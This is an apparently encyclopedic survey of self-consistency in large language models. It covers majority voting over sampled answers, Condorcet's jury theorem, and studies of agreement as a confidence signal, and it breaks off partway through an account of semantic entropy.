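# Self-consistency of model answers as a signal of correctness and of human preference

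## What agreement among a model's answers measures

Self-consistency, in research on large language models, is the degree to which a model gives the same answer when asked the same question several times. Given an arithmetic problem ten times, a model may answer "18" every time, or it may give six different numbers. Since 2022 researchers have treated that difference as evidence. Some return the most common answer instead of the answer from a single attempt. Others use the amount of agreement as a confidence score, train a model on the answers it repeats most, or ask a model to make the same comparison many times to estimate which of two responses people would prefer. Agreement is attractive because measuring it takes only computing time and doesn't require knowing the right answer. For the same reason, agreement can be high on a wrong answer.

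### Sampling, temperature and the agreement rate

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step the model scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, and a program samples one token according to those probabilities. Temperature is a number $T$ that divides the scores before the conversion, so that a token with score $z_i$ gets a probability proportional to $e^{z_i/T}$. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1, they have probabilities of about 0.94 and 0.06 at 0.5, and about 0.67 and 0.33 at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, in which the program always takes the most probable token and the model repeats itself almost word for word. An agreement rate of 1 at temperature zero therefore carries no information, and agreement rates from different temperatures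 are not directly comparable.

A single early token can change everything the model writes after it. If the prompt asks for intermediate steps, each sample contains a reasoning path, a chain of steps that ends in an answer. Two paths can set up a sum differently and still arrive at 18. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced voting over such paths, counting only the final answers.

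The agreement rate is the share of samples that give the most common answer. If seven samples out of ten end in 18, two in 26 and one in 14, the agreement rate is 0.7 and the majority vote returns 18. The vote is strictly a plurality vote, because the most common answer wins even if only 30% of the samples give it.

### Other things that go by the name of consistency

The agreement rate describes repeated answers to one question. Papers also use "consistency" to describe a model judge, which is a language model that scores responses or picks the better of two. A judge's repeatability is how often it gives the same verdict when it sees the same item again. A highly repeatable judge can still be useless. For example, a judge that always picks the first response shown would give the same verdict every time it saw the same pair in the same order.

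Coherence is a separate property that concerns how answers to different questions fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the example of a group judging whether economic growth will increase, whether some climate goals will be missed, and whether the first implies the second. It is inconsistent to accept the first claim and the implication but deny the second claim. A language model could nevertheless give those three answers in all twenty of twenty samples. Its agreement rate would be 1 on every question, and at least one of the answers would be false. Checking for coherence can expose this kind of error when asking the same questions again cannot, although a coherent set of answers can also be entirely false.

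### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematics of voting for the truth goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, who published his jury theorem in 1785. Take a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and an odd number $n$ of voters. Each voter is right with the same probability $p$, and the votes are independent, meaning that one voter's being right does not change the chance that another is. The probability that the majority is right is then

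$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

The theorem is that if $p$ exceeds one half, $P_n$ rises with $n$ and tends to 1. For a language model, the voters are samples, and $p$ is the chance that a single sample answers the given question correctly.

With five votes and $p=0.6$, the majority is right if at least three votes are correct. The probabilities of exactly three, four and five correct votes are 0.3456, 0.2592 and 0.0778, which add up to 0.683. With $p=0.4$, the same sum is 0.317. For larger votes, List and Goodin (2001) calculated the values at $p=0.6$ in *Epistemic Democracy*, and subtracting these from 1 gives the values at $p=0.4$.

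| Votes | One vote right 60% of the time | One vote right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 5 | 0.683 | 0.317 |
| 11 | 0.753 | 0.247 |
| 51 | 0.926 | 0.074 |
| 101 | 0.979 | 0.021 |

Adding two voters shows why the columns diverge. The new pair can change the result only when a single vote separates the two sides. Either both new voters are right and overturn a wrong majority, or both are wrong and overturn a right one. The ratio of the first probability to the second is $p$ to $1-p$. The new pair therefore overturns three wrong majorities for every two right ones when $p$ is 0.6, and two wrong majorities for every three right ones when $p$ is 0.4.

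The same calculation applies when a model judge compares two responses repeatedly. In *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024) used it to analyse a knockout tournament in which a model compares each pair of candidate solutions several times and the more frequent winner advances. Their guarantee of success requires the judge to be right more than half the time on every pairing of a correct solution with an incorrect one, which they concede is restrictive. If the judge tends to favour the incorrect solution in a pair, more comparisons make that solution more likely to advance.

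### More than two possible answers

Many questions that researchers ask language models have more than two possible answers, and in those cases the correct answer does not need a probability above one half to be the likely winner of a large vote. List and Goodin proved that under plurality voting with independent votes, if the correct option is more likely to be chosen than each wrong option, its chance of winning approaches 1 as the number of votes grows.

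Suppose a model answers each of two questions correctly in 40% of its samples. On the first question, four different wrong answers each appear in 15% of samples, so forty samples would contain on average 16 correct answers and 6 of each wrong answer. On the second, one wrong answer appears in 45% of samples and another in 15%, so forty samples would contain on average 18 copies of the leading wrong answer and 16 correct answers. As the number of samples grows, the probability that the vote selects the correct answer approaches 1 on the first question and 0 on the second.

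How fast the vote settles on the most common answer depends on the margin $\gamma$, the gap in probability between that answer and the runner-up. According to a bound in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026), $K$ samples with $m$ possible answers return the most probable one with probability at least $1-(m-1)e^{-K\gamma^2/2}$. When the wrong answers split 15/15/15/15, the margin is 0.25, and 200 samples guarantee a probability of at least 0.992. When they split 45/15, the margin is 0.05, and the same guarantee takes about 4,450 samples. The bound is conservative, so real votes settle sooner, but the dependence on the square of the margin is what matters in practice. A vote of forty on the 45/15 question will often come out right by luck, but drawing more samples makes this less likely because the most common answer is wrong.

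With many samples, the agreement rate approaches 0.40 on the question where the vote is right and 0.45 on the question where it is wrong, so anyone who ranked the two answers by agreement would trust the wrong one more.

Whether voting picks the correct answer therefore depends on how the errors are spread. Wang and colleagues hypothesised that correct reasoning processes, even when diverse, tend to agree on a final answer more than incorrect ones do. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) describes the most favourable case, in which an answer with only 20% of the samples wins because the other 80% all differ from one another. In the least favourable case, every error lands on the same wrong answer, so the correct answer needs more than half the samples, as in Condorcet's two-option case. Chen and colleagues point out that a correct answer with a probability of 45% loses in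 the long run to a wrong one with 46%.

Real models scatter their errors enough for voting to help. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed a public log in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, answered each of 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times. A single sample was right about 27% of the time, and the majority vote was right on 45% of problems. The model got more than half its answers right on only 20% of problems. So on over half of the problems the vote got right, the correct answer made up no more than half of the samples and won because the wrong answers were spread out. But the vote's accuracy had levelled off by about 64 samples, even though at least one of the 256 answers was correct on 88% of problems. The vote's accuracy converges to the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct, and taking more samples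 doesn't raise that share.

Sometimes the majority vote is wrong and no other way of choosing among the samples would help, because none of them is correct. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) reports results for three models on 150 questions, with 16 responses to each. The vote was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one response was correct 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the 16 responses included a correct answer in 43% of cases and none in the other 57%.

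Raising the temperature makes a model's answers more varied. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) explains that this variety helps a vote only if it makes the correct answer more common than every other answer, and that it can also lower the correct answer's rank. Drawing more samples from a fixed model at a fixed temperature reveals the model's most probable answer but cannot show whether that answer is true.

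### How independent samples share an error

Samples from one model satisfy Condorcet's independence assumption in a narrow sense. The program draws each sample with fresh random numbers, and no sample has access to another, so once the model, the prompt and the temperature are fixed, the samples are independent draws from one distribution. But if training has made a mistaken formula the model's most likely choice, every sample is more likely to use that formula than any other, and drawing more samples doesn't correct this. Similarly, averaging a thousand readings from a scale that reads two kilograms heavy removes most of the random variation, but the average is still about two kilograms too high.

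Human juries have the same problem. Even jurors who never speak to one another may all have heard the same lying witness, so if one errs, the others are more likely to err too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that such votes are independent only if the shared influences are held fixed, which endangers the other assumption, that each voter is right more than half the time. A juror who is usually right may still be likely to err in the case with the lying witness.

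Majority voting can lower accuracy even when a model is right more than half the time on average. Suppose half the questions on a two-option test are easy, and the model answers them correctly in 90% of samples. The other half are misleading, and it answers those correctly in 30%. Its average accuracy is 60%, for which Condorcet's formula gives a five-vote accuracy of 68.3%. But a majority of five votes is right 99.1% of the time on the easy questions and 16.3% on the misleading ones. The average is 57.7%, which is worse than taking one sample, and it approaches 50% as the number of samples grows.

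Bay and Yearick measured both kinds of dependence on the Llama log, which covers five separate runs. The model's success rate on a given problem barely changed from run to run, with an estimated dependence of 0.0007 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (total). But when all the problems were pooled, the correctness of two samples on the same problem had a correlation of 0.40. Almost all of that correlation came from some problems being easy for the model and others hard. Better random numbers would not reduce it, and adding other models helps only to the extent that their errors differ.

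### Scoring agreement as a signal

A low agreement rate may be a useful warning even where the vote cannot be improved. Tests of this idea often use two measures, calibration and AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Calibration is how closely a score matches the frequency of being right. If agreement is calibrated, the majority answer is correct on 80% of the questions with an agreement rate of 0.8. AUROC measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

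A score can have a high AUROC without being calibrated, and vice versa. Halving every agreement rate doesn't change the AUROC, but it makes a calibrated score uncalibrated. A score that assigns every question the model's average accuracy is calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it doesn't separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Choosing which answers to send to a human checker requires good ranking, whereas reading 0.8 as a four-in-five chance of being correct requires calibration.

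### Correctness and preference as targets

Both measures require a fact that settles whether an answer was right. Arithmetic problems have an answer key, and tests can play a similar role for a computer program, as can a proof checker for a formal proof. A check that does not depend on the model's own evaluation is called a verifier.

Preference has no answer key, so researchers use preference labels instead. Each label records which of two responses a person, or a model standing in for a person, preferred. Researchers use many of these labels to train a reward model to score the preferred response higher. They can then train another model to produce responses that score higher.

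People disagree about these comparisons. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer response A and 40 prefer B. A judge that always picks A matches 60% of the individual labels, which is the most any judge can match without information about the individual annotator. Its agreement rate is 1, which doesn't reflect the disagreement among annotators. A judge that picks A in 60% of its samples reproduces the split, but a single verdict from it matches a random annotator only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A majority vote over its samples raises the match back to 60% but loses the information about the split. Which judge is better depends on the purpose, but the best available description of what people want in this comparison is the proportion who prefer A, 0.6.

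Political theorists have a related dispute about elections. List and Goodin contrast epistemic democrats, who think a vote tracks an independent truth, with procedural democrats, who think the right outcome is whatever a fair procedure produces. Jury theorems belong to the epistemic side. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they require a fact about which answer is correct that does not depend on the voting process. Judgments of taste, such as which of several poems is best, may have no such fact, but narrowing the question can often supply one. For example, there is a fact about which poem most of a given hundred annotators would choose, and a model can get it wrong.

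The spread of a model's verdicts depends on its probabilities at a chosen temperature, whereas the spread of human opinion comes from differences between people. A model can split 60 to 40 on a comparison about which nearly everyone agrees, or return the same verdict in every sample on a comparison that divides people evenly. Condorcet's theorem gives no reason to expect the two proportions to match, so researchers have to check whether they do against human labels.

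## The 2022 method: sample many reasoning paths and take the most common answer

Wang and colleagues, a team at Google, tested voting on questions with an answer key, so they could check directly whether the most common answer was right. At the time, researchers usually got reasoning out of a model by chain-of-thought prompting. The prompt contains a few worked examples, and the model imitates them by writing out intermediate steps before it answers. Greedy decoding then produced a single reasoning path for each question. Wang and colleagues kept the prompts and replaced the greedy decoding with this procedure:

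1. Put worked examples in front of the question (eight for arithmetic, four to seven for commonsense questions).
2. Sample 40 responses at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the model.
3. Read off the final answer from each response, which is whatever follows "The answer is", and ignore the reasoning.
4. Return the answer that occurs most often.

In one of the paper's examples, Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. The question is how far he rode between the stops. The greedy path subtracts 20 from 60 and gets 40. One sampled path subtracts both 20 and 15 from 60. Another places the second stop at mile 45 and subtracts 20. Both sampled paths get the correct answer, 25.

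Their hypothesis that correct paths agree more than incorrect ones assumes that a hard problem can usually be solved in several valid ways. Suppose the model's most likely path has a probability of 0.3 and ends in a wrong answer, while four other paths with a probability of 0.15 each end in the right one. The right answer then has a total probability of 0.6. The share of sampled paths that end in a given answer estimates that answer's total probability.

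### What voting gained in 2022

Wang and colleagues tested UL2-20B, LaMDA-137B, PaLM-540B and GPT-3 (20B means 20 billion parameters). They ran the 40-path vote ten times and averaged the results. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the greedy answer first and the vote second. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, AQuA has multiple-choice algebra questions, StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer, and ARC-challenge has school science questions.

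| Model | GSM8K | AQuA | StrategyQA | ARC-challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2-20B | 4.1 → 7.3 | 23.6 → 26.9 | 53.3 → 54.9 | 42.9 → 49.5 |
| LaMDA-137B | 17.1 → 27.7 | 17.7 → 26.8 | 65.4 → 67.8 | 55.1 → 59.8 |
| PaLM-540B | 56.5 → 74.4 | 35.8 → 48.3 | 75.3 → 81.6 | 85.2 → 88.7 |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1 → 78.0 | 39.8 → 52.0 | 73.4 → 79.8 | 83.6 → 87.5 |

On GSM8K, the two strongest models gained about 18 points each, and the weakest, UL2, gained three. UL2 scored zero with or without voting on a task that involved giving the last letters of four words. These scores are now of historical interest because some recent models answer nearly every GSM8K problem correctly in one attempt.

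Most of the improvement came from the first few paths. On AQuA, UL2 was right 19.7% of the time with one sampled path, 24.9% with five, 25.3% with ten and 26.9% with forty. Greedy decoding scored 23.6%, which is better than one sampled path but worse than a vote over five. Wang and colleagues recommend starting with five or ten paths.

The variety of the paths also mattered. When LaMDA answered GSM8K greedily under 40 different orderings of the worked examples, a vote reached 19.2%, compared with 27.7% for 40 sampled paths. Voting also made up for errors in the prompt. Replacing the numbers in the worked examples' reasoning with random ones lowered LaMDA's greedy score from 17.1% to 14.9%, but a vote with the same faulty prompt scored 23.4%.

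### Counting votes and weighing them

Wang and colleagues tested giving more weight to paths to which PaLM assigned higher probability. Weighting each path's vote by the product of its token probabilities scored 59.9% on GSM8K, far below the 74.4% of the plain vote. This product shrinks with every token and differs enormously between paths, so one or two paths can decide the result. Weighting by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which removes the effect of length, scored 74.1%. However, these weights were nearly equal for good and bad solutions, so the weighted vote was almost the same as a plain count.

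They also averaged the normalised weights for each answer instead of adding them, which removes the effect of how often an answer occurs. Accuracy fell to 22.1%, less than half the greedy score, so nearly all the useful information was in the frequency. Later weighting schemes have not clearly improved on the plain vote. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared 280 combinations of method, dataset and model with it and found none that beat it after statistical correction.

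Wang and colleagues also plotted accuracy on GSM8K against the share of paths that agreed with the winning answer and found the two highly correlated. They suggested using low agreement as a sign that the model's answer is uncertain. This was a side result on one dataset. Later researchers tested agreement as a confidence score on much harder questions.

### Voting with recent models

*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) repeated the experiment with four recent models on 100 GSM8K problems, using one, five and twenty paths.

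| Model | 1 path | 5 paths | 20 paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.0% | 90.0% | 86.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.0% | 74.3% | 74.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 98.0% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| Gemini-3-flash | 81.0% | 86.0% | 83.0% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain at five paths is statistically significant (p = 0.031), and one such result among eight comparisons is weak evidence. The single-path scores are also suspiciously low. PaLM reached 74% on GSM8K with voting in 2022, and it would be strange if GPT-5.2 barely beat that on a single attempt while DeepSeek solved almost everything. Mehta cut responses off at 1,024 tokens, and the grading program took the last number in the text when it found no recognisable answer, so some of the recorded errors may be formatting failures. Claude's 74.3% cannot be a score out of 100 problems, so some problems probably dropped out of its multi-path runs.

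Mehta mainly asked whether voting makes reasoning more faithful, meaning that the written steps actually produced the answer. The test was to ask the model for the answer alone and count a reasoning path as faithful if its answer differed from that direct answer. The share of faithful paths barely changed for GPT-5.2, from 0.54 with one path to 0.50 with twenty. For Claude it rose from 0.27 with one path to 0.89 with five, then fell to 0.66 with twenty. Mehta suggests that Claude overthinks when it has to produce several paths and second-guesses correct first intuitions.

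The design doesn't support that explanation. The model wrote each path from the same prompt at the same temperature, without access to the others, so it had nothing to second-guess. The score is an average over individual paths, so sampling more of them should make it more precise without shifting it. A jump from 0.27 to 0.89 therefore suggests a fault in the measurement or a change in the conditions. The test is also crude, because it counts a path as faithful when the path leads the model to abandon a correct direct answer, but not when the path carefully confirms one. Mehta's data don't show whether the paths behind a winning answer are more faithful than the rest.

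Other studies of strong models found small gains. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 98% to 99.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems with 15 paths, at about 15 times the cost. A second model chose the most consistent answer in that study, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of counting votes. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tests vote counting on the American law school admission test. GPT-5 gave the same answer in all five samples on 97.4% of the 77 questions in an official test, and voting changed nothing. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, voting corrected 18 of GPT-5's answers and made none wrong. When the strongest models missed a question, they were typically wrong in all five samples, and voting can't correct these self-consistent errors.

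Voting has more room to help or hurt small models. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared greedy answers with five-path votes for two models of at most about a billion parameters. Voting raised accuracy by 1.5 to 7 points in seven of eight combinations of model, numerical precision and mathematics test, and lowered it by 3 points in the other. For Qwen-2.5-0.5B on GSM8K, voting corrected the greedy answer on 12% of problems and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one on 10.5%, for a net gain of 1.5 points. In 80–90% of the cases where voting introduced an error, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes, so sampling more paths might have favored the correct answer.

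### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, asked GPT-3.5 each multiple-choice question up to 1,000 times. On AVERITEC, a set of 500 fact-checking questions, the vote's accuracy first rose with the number of samples and then declined. They attribute this to a mix of easy questions, where the correct answer is the model's most probable answer, and hard ones, where some wrong answer is more probable. For example, a single sample was right 67% of the time on one easy claim, while on one hard claim the correct answer had a probability of 34% and a wrong one 56%.

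The overall curve bends because accuracy rises on the easy questions and falls on the hard ones at different speeds. Take a two-option test on which half the questions are easy, with each sample right 85% of the time, and half are hard, with each sample right 40% of the time. Their formula gives these accuracies:

| Votes | Easy half | Hard half | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 40.0% | 62.5% |
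| 3 | 93.9% | 35.2% | 64.6% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 31.7% | 64.5% |
| 7 | 98.8% | 29.0% | 63.9% |
| 51 | 100.0% | 7.4% | 53.7% |

Near-ties, the only results that two extra votes can change, soon become rare on questions the model gets right 85% of the time, so the easy half has little left to gain after five votes. They remain common on the 40% questions, which go on losing. In the formula, the effect of adding two votes to $K$ existing ones is proportional to

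$$\alpha\,(2p_1-1)\,[p_1(1-p_1)]^{M}-(1-\alpha)\,(1-2p_2)\,[p_2(1-p_2)]^{M},\qquad M=\tfrac{K+1}{2},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of easy questions and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the chances that one sample is right on an easy and on a hard question. The first term is the gain and the second the loss. As $M$ grows, the term whose probability is closer to one half shrinks more slowly and eventually dominates. With 0.85 and 0.4 that is the loss, so accuracy must fall in the end, and it rises at first only if more than about 35% of the questions are easy. If instead the easy questions are the closer calls, accuracy can fall before it rises.

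Chen, Davis and colleagues also derive the best number of votes, which is about four in this example. Finding it for a real test requires a sample of questions with known answers, to estimate how many questions are easy and how easy they are.

Majority voting can raise a model's average accuracy while making it less likely to be right on most questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) tested two small models on 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond. Taking the most common of 64 answers instead of a single answer raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9%, but lowered its chance of being right on 56.6% of the questions. Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose from 27.3% to 31.3%, while its chance of being right fell on 65.7% of the questions. This can happen because a question the model gets right in 20% of samples can lose at most 20 points, while one where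 the correct answer is the most common, at 40% of samples, can gain up to 60.

Asking the same model for more reasoning does little to correct the answers the vote gets wrong. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* describes a test that replaced the majority answer when at least six of eight further responses agreed on a different one. New reasoning paths rarely met that condition. When the model instead wrote programs to solve the problem and a computer ran them, the replacements corrected 2.6 answers per 100 cases and made no correct answers wrong.

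### Voting when no two answers match

Counting identical answers works for numbers and multiple-choice letters, but not for summaries, because two good summaries of the same report will almost never be identical and each would get one vote. In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) instead put all the sampled responses, usually eight, into one prompt and asked the model to select the most consistent one. If the question calls for a list of names and every response gives a different list, the model can still pick the list whose names appear most often in the others.

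Universal self-consistency nearly matched ordinary voting where voting was possible. Google's PaLM 2-L scored 85.7% on GSM8K with greedy decoding, 90.4% with a counted vote and 90.2% with universal self-consistency. On free-form answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the share rated truthful by another model trained on human judgments rose from 62.1% to 67.7%. But accuracy on GSM8K fell when the prompt contained 16 responses instead of eight, perhaps because the model counts poorly over a long text. For summaries, asking for the most detailed response gave a better match to human-written references than asking for the most consistent one, which suggests that agreement is not the best criterion for summaries.

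*Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (Oh and Lee, 2026) introduced *latent self-consistency*, which compares the responses as vectors instead. The method adds six special tokens to the end of each response and averages the model's internal representations of them to get one vector per response. Oh and Lee trained only these six tokens, so that responses with the same answer get similar vectors and responses with different answers get dissimilar ones. The method then selects the response most similar to the others, giving close matches extra weight so that outliers have little influence.

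They tested it on three open-weight models with ten responses per question. On short answers it was about as accurate as counting, averaging 72.3% against 72.2% for counting with Llama 3.1 8B, and 76.8% against 77.1% with Qwen3-8B. It added at most 0.9% to the running time, while universal self-consistency added between 7% and 18%. Its choice also belonged to the most common group of answers more often, 97.8% of the time on short-answer tests and 92.4% on long-answer ones, compared with 88.2% and 79.6% for universal self-consistency. Chance accounts for part of all these figures, because a random choice often falls in the most common group too. Across all the tests with Llama 3.1 8B, a random choice did so 74.9% of the time and universal self-consistency 79.1%.

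Finding the majority more reliably did not always produce better answers. With Llama 3.3 70B on free-form TruthfulQA questions, latent self-consistency picked a majority response 94.1% of the time and universal self-consistency 86.5%. Yet GPT-4.1 judged 48.8% of the answers chosen by the latent method to be truthful, compared with 50.6% for universal self-consistency. Oh and Lee attribute such cases to biases in the selection rule that happen to favour better answers.

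## Agreement as a confidence score: 265,000 samples on hard questions

Wang and colleagues suggested treating low agreement as a warning because agreement correlated with accuracy on grade-school word problems. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested the idea on much harder questions. Fifty-three people in a graduate computer science course each drew 50 samples, at a temperature of 1, for every question on their list, collecting 265,000 answers to 394 questions in total. About half the questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question, and half from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

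The students used OpenAI's gpt-4.1-nano, gpt-4.1-mini and gpt-4.1, listed here from smallest to largest. Each student compared two set-ups on the same questions: nano against mini, mini with and without an instruction to reason step by step, or mini against gpt-4.1. The students' question lists overlapped, so an average of 2.5 students sampled each question in each set-up. This overlap helps show whether a confident error came from one student's prompt or also appeared under another's.

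### How well agreement predicted a correct vote

Agreement correlated positively with the correctness of the majority answer in all twelve combinations of set-up and test, with Spearman coefficients between 0.20 and 0.59. Spearman's coefficient compares two rankings and equals 1 when they match exactly. It can't reach 1 here because correctness has only two values. If half the answers are right, the coefficient reaches only about 0.87 when every right answer has higher agreement than every wrong one.

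The AUROC, which would be 0.5 by chance, is easier to interpret. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, calculated it from Ding's data and got values from 0.61 for gpt-4.1 on GPQA to 0.85 for mini on AIME.

The table shows Ding's results on GPQA. An entry is one student's set of 50 samples on one question.

| Model | Average agreement rate | Vote correct | Entries with agreement of 0.8 or more | Vote wrong in those entries |
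|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 0.76 | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.82 | 52% | 62% | 36% |
| gpt-4.1-mini, step by step | 0.79 | 58% | 59% | 28% |
| gpt-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 77% | 48% |

The largest model, gpt-4.1, agreed with itself most, but its majority answer was no more accurate than mini's. Its agreement rate was at least 0.8 in 77% of entries, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those, compared with 52% of all entries. That is a reduction of only four points, while the other rows show reductions of 10 to 14 points. Ding's 95% confidence interval for the 48% figure runs from 40% to 56%, which includes the overall rate of 52%, so high agreement from gpt-4.1 may have carried almost no information on this test.

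Even unanimous agreement was weak evidence that an answer was correct. Zhang and colleagues report that all 50 samples agreed in 227 of gpt-4.1's 450 GPQA entries, and the answer was right in 59% of those.

Ding suggests that post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be correct, but the study didn't test this explanation. It also didn't find a confidence score that was clearly better than agreement. On 50 GPQA questions, mini's agreement rate correlated with correctness at 0.31, compared with 0.21 for the confidence the model stated in words and 0.19 for P(True), the probability it gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is right. With so few questions, these differences could easily be due to chance.

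Zhang and colleagues also examined why samples agree so much on wrong answers. They used some of a model's runs to estimate how often it gives each wrong answer to a question, then simulated independent samples with those probabilities. For five open-weight models with a fixed prompt, the simulation reproduced essentially all of the agreement behind wrong votes. A model's tendency to give a particular wrong answer to each question is therefore enough to explain that agreement, without any dependence between samples. For the gpt-4.1 family, the simulation reproduced less of the agreement, 81–93% on GPQA and 59–78% on AIME. That shortfall may come from the students' different prompts, which the open-weight experiment didn't have.

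### Shuffling the options

On a multiple-choice test, a model's samples can agree because the model favours a position. If it tends to choose C when it doesn't know the answer, it may choose C in all 50 samples, giving an agreement rate of 1. Moving the option at C to A would then change its answer.

Ding checked for this on 48 GPQA questions, chosen so that each letter was correct on 12 of them. Mini and gpt-4.1 answered every question 50 times with the options in their original order and 50 times in each of two random orders. With shuffling, the accuracy of mini's majority vote fell from 50% to 29%, and that of gpt-4.1 fell from 46% to 39%. Mini's majority answer had the same content in all three orders on only 35% of questions, compared with 56% for gpt-4.1. With or without shuffling, both models chose D about 15% or 16% of the time, while an even spread would be 25%.

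Ding concludes that a meaningful share of the apparent confidence comes from the position of the answer options. The experiment shows that the models avoid D whatever it contains, but it is less clear how much of the agreement this explains. The confidence intervals for mini's accuracy overlap (35–65% before shuffling and 19–41% after). A fixed bias against D also can't explain the fall in accuracy, because D was correct on a quarter of the questions before the shuffle and should be correct on about a quarter after it.

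Mini's majority answers were also unstable without deliberate shuffling. When Zhang and colleagues paired runs by different students, the majority answer differed on 40% of GPQA questions, and on 17% even when the agreement rate in one of the two runs was at least 0.98. So some of the changes after shuffling may have nothing to do with position. A more direct test would measure how often near-unanimous answers change when only the order of the options changes.

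Other confident errors recurred across students. On 28% of GPQA questions, every student who tested gpt-4.1 got an agreement rate of at least 0.8 with no more than 30% of samples correct. Often only two or three students had tested it on a given question, and Ding notes that a few GPQA questions seem ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key. Still, errors that recur under different prompts are unlikely to be sampling noise.

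### The check on Claude models

Ding ran a smaller test on three of Anthropic's Claude models, with ten samples for each of the 48 GPQA questions. Opus 4.7, the largest, had the highest average agreement, 0.94. On questions where its agreement was at least 0.8, its majority answer was wrong 36% of the time, compared with 20% for the mid-sized Sonnet 4.6. This resembles the comparison between gpt-4.1 and mini. But the smallest model, Haiku 4.5, was wrong most often, at 43%, so agreement isn't always less informative in larger models.

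This evidence is weak. Opus's vote was right on 58% of questions and Sonnet's on 63%, a difference of about two questions. Ding also couldn't control the temperature or turn off the models' internal reasoning. When gpt-4.1 and either of the two smaller Claude models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option more often than by chance, so agreement between models from different companies is not independent confirmation either.

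### Where agreement was useful

Agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. Ding simulated a rule that stopped once the samples reached a consensus. The rule averaged 19.8 samples per question instead of 50, and the majority answer was wrong just as often. For mini with step-by-step reasoning, it used 82% fewer samples. Early agreement predicts the answer the full vote will return, and the rule works whether or not that answer is correct.

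The results were worse when Ding used low agreement to decide which questions to pass to a larger model. The best version reached 36% accuracy, compared with 34% for passing questions at random and 40% for using mini for every question. The procedure sent the difficult questions to gpt-4.1, which was more confident than mini but no more accurate.

Agreement worked best as a confidence score on AIME, where mini's correlations were between 0.52 and 0.59, compared with 0.26 to 0.38 on GPQA. A model that is guessing is less likely to repeat an answer on AIME, which has a thousand possible answers, than on GPQA, which has four. Telling mini to reason step by step raised the accuracy of its samples by about seven points on both tests, but Ding found at most a marginal improvement in how well agreement predicted a correct vote.

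### How far the 48% figure reaches

The students wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, so their runs are not fully independent. They also didn't record which version of each model they used. Ding therefore repeated the comparison between mini and gpt-4.1 with recorded versions, taking 20 samples on each of 48 GPQA questions. Agreement was again higher for gpt-4.1 (0.89 against 0.82), and each model's vote was right on 48% of the questions. The difference between the models in how well agreement predicted correctness was not statistically significant. The main study included no models trained to reason before answering, and Althoubi found that reasoning can make errors more consistent.

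The 48% figure doesn't describe today's strongest models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, according to Vellum, a software company that summarised the announcement. Even if all of Astra's answers were unanimous, only about 4% would be wrong. But its accuracy doesn't show whether agreement would help identify the wrong ones.

### Errors that every sample repeats

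Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied these self-consistent errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took a model's greedy answer to a question and drew 15 more samples at a temperature of 0.5. They counted a wrong greedy answer as a self-consistent error if all 15 samples meant the same thing, and as an inconsistent error if the samples differed in meaning. This standard is strict, because a wrong answer with a 95% chance of appearing in each sample would appear in all 15 only about 46% of the time.

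They then tested whether existing methods could detect such errors. One of these was semantic entropy, which extends the idea of agreement to answers in free text. As *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) explains, the method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group answers that mean the same thing. A language model trained to recognise entailment checks whether each of two answers implies the other, so "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" go into one group.
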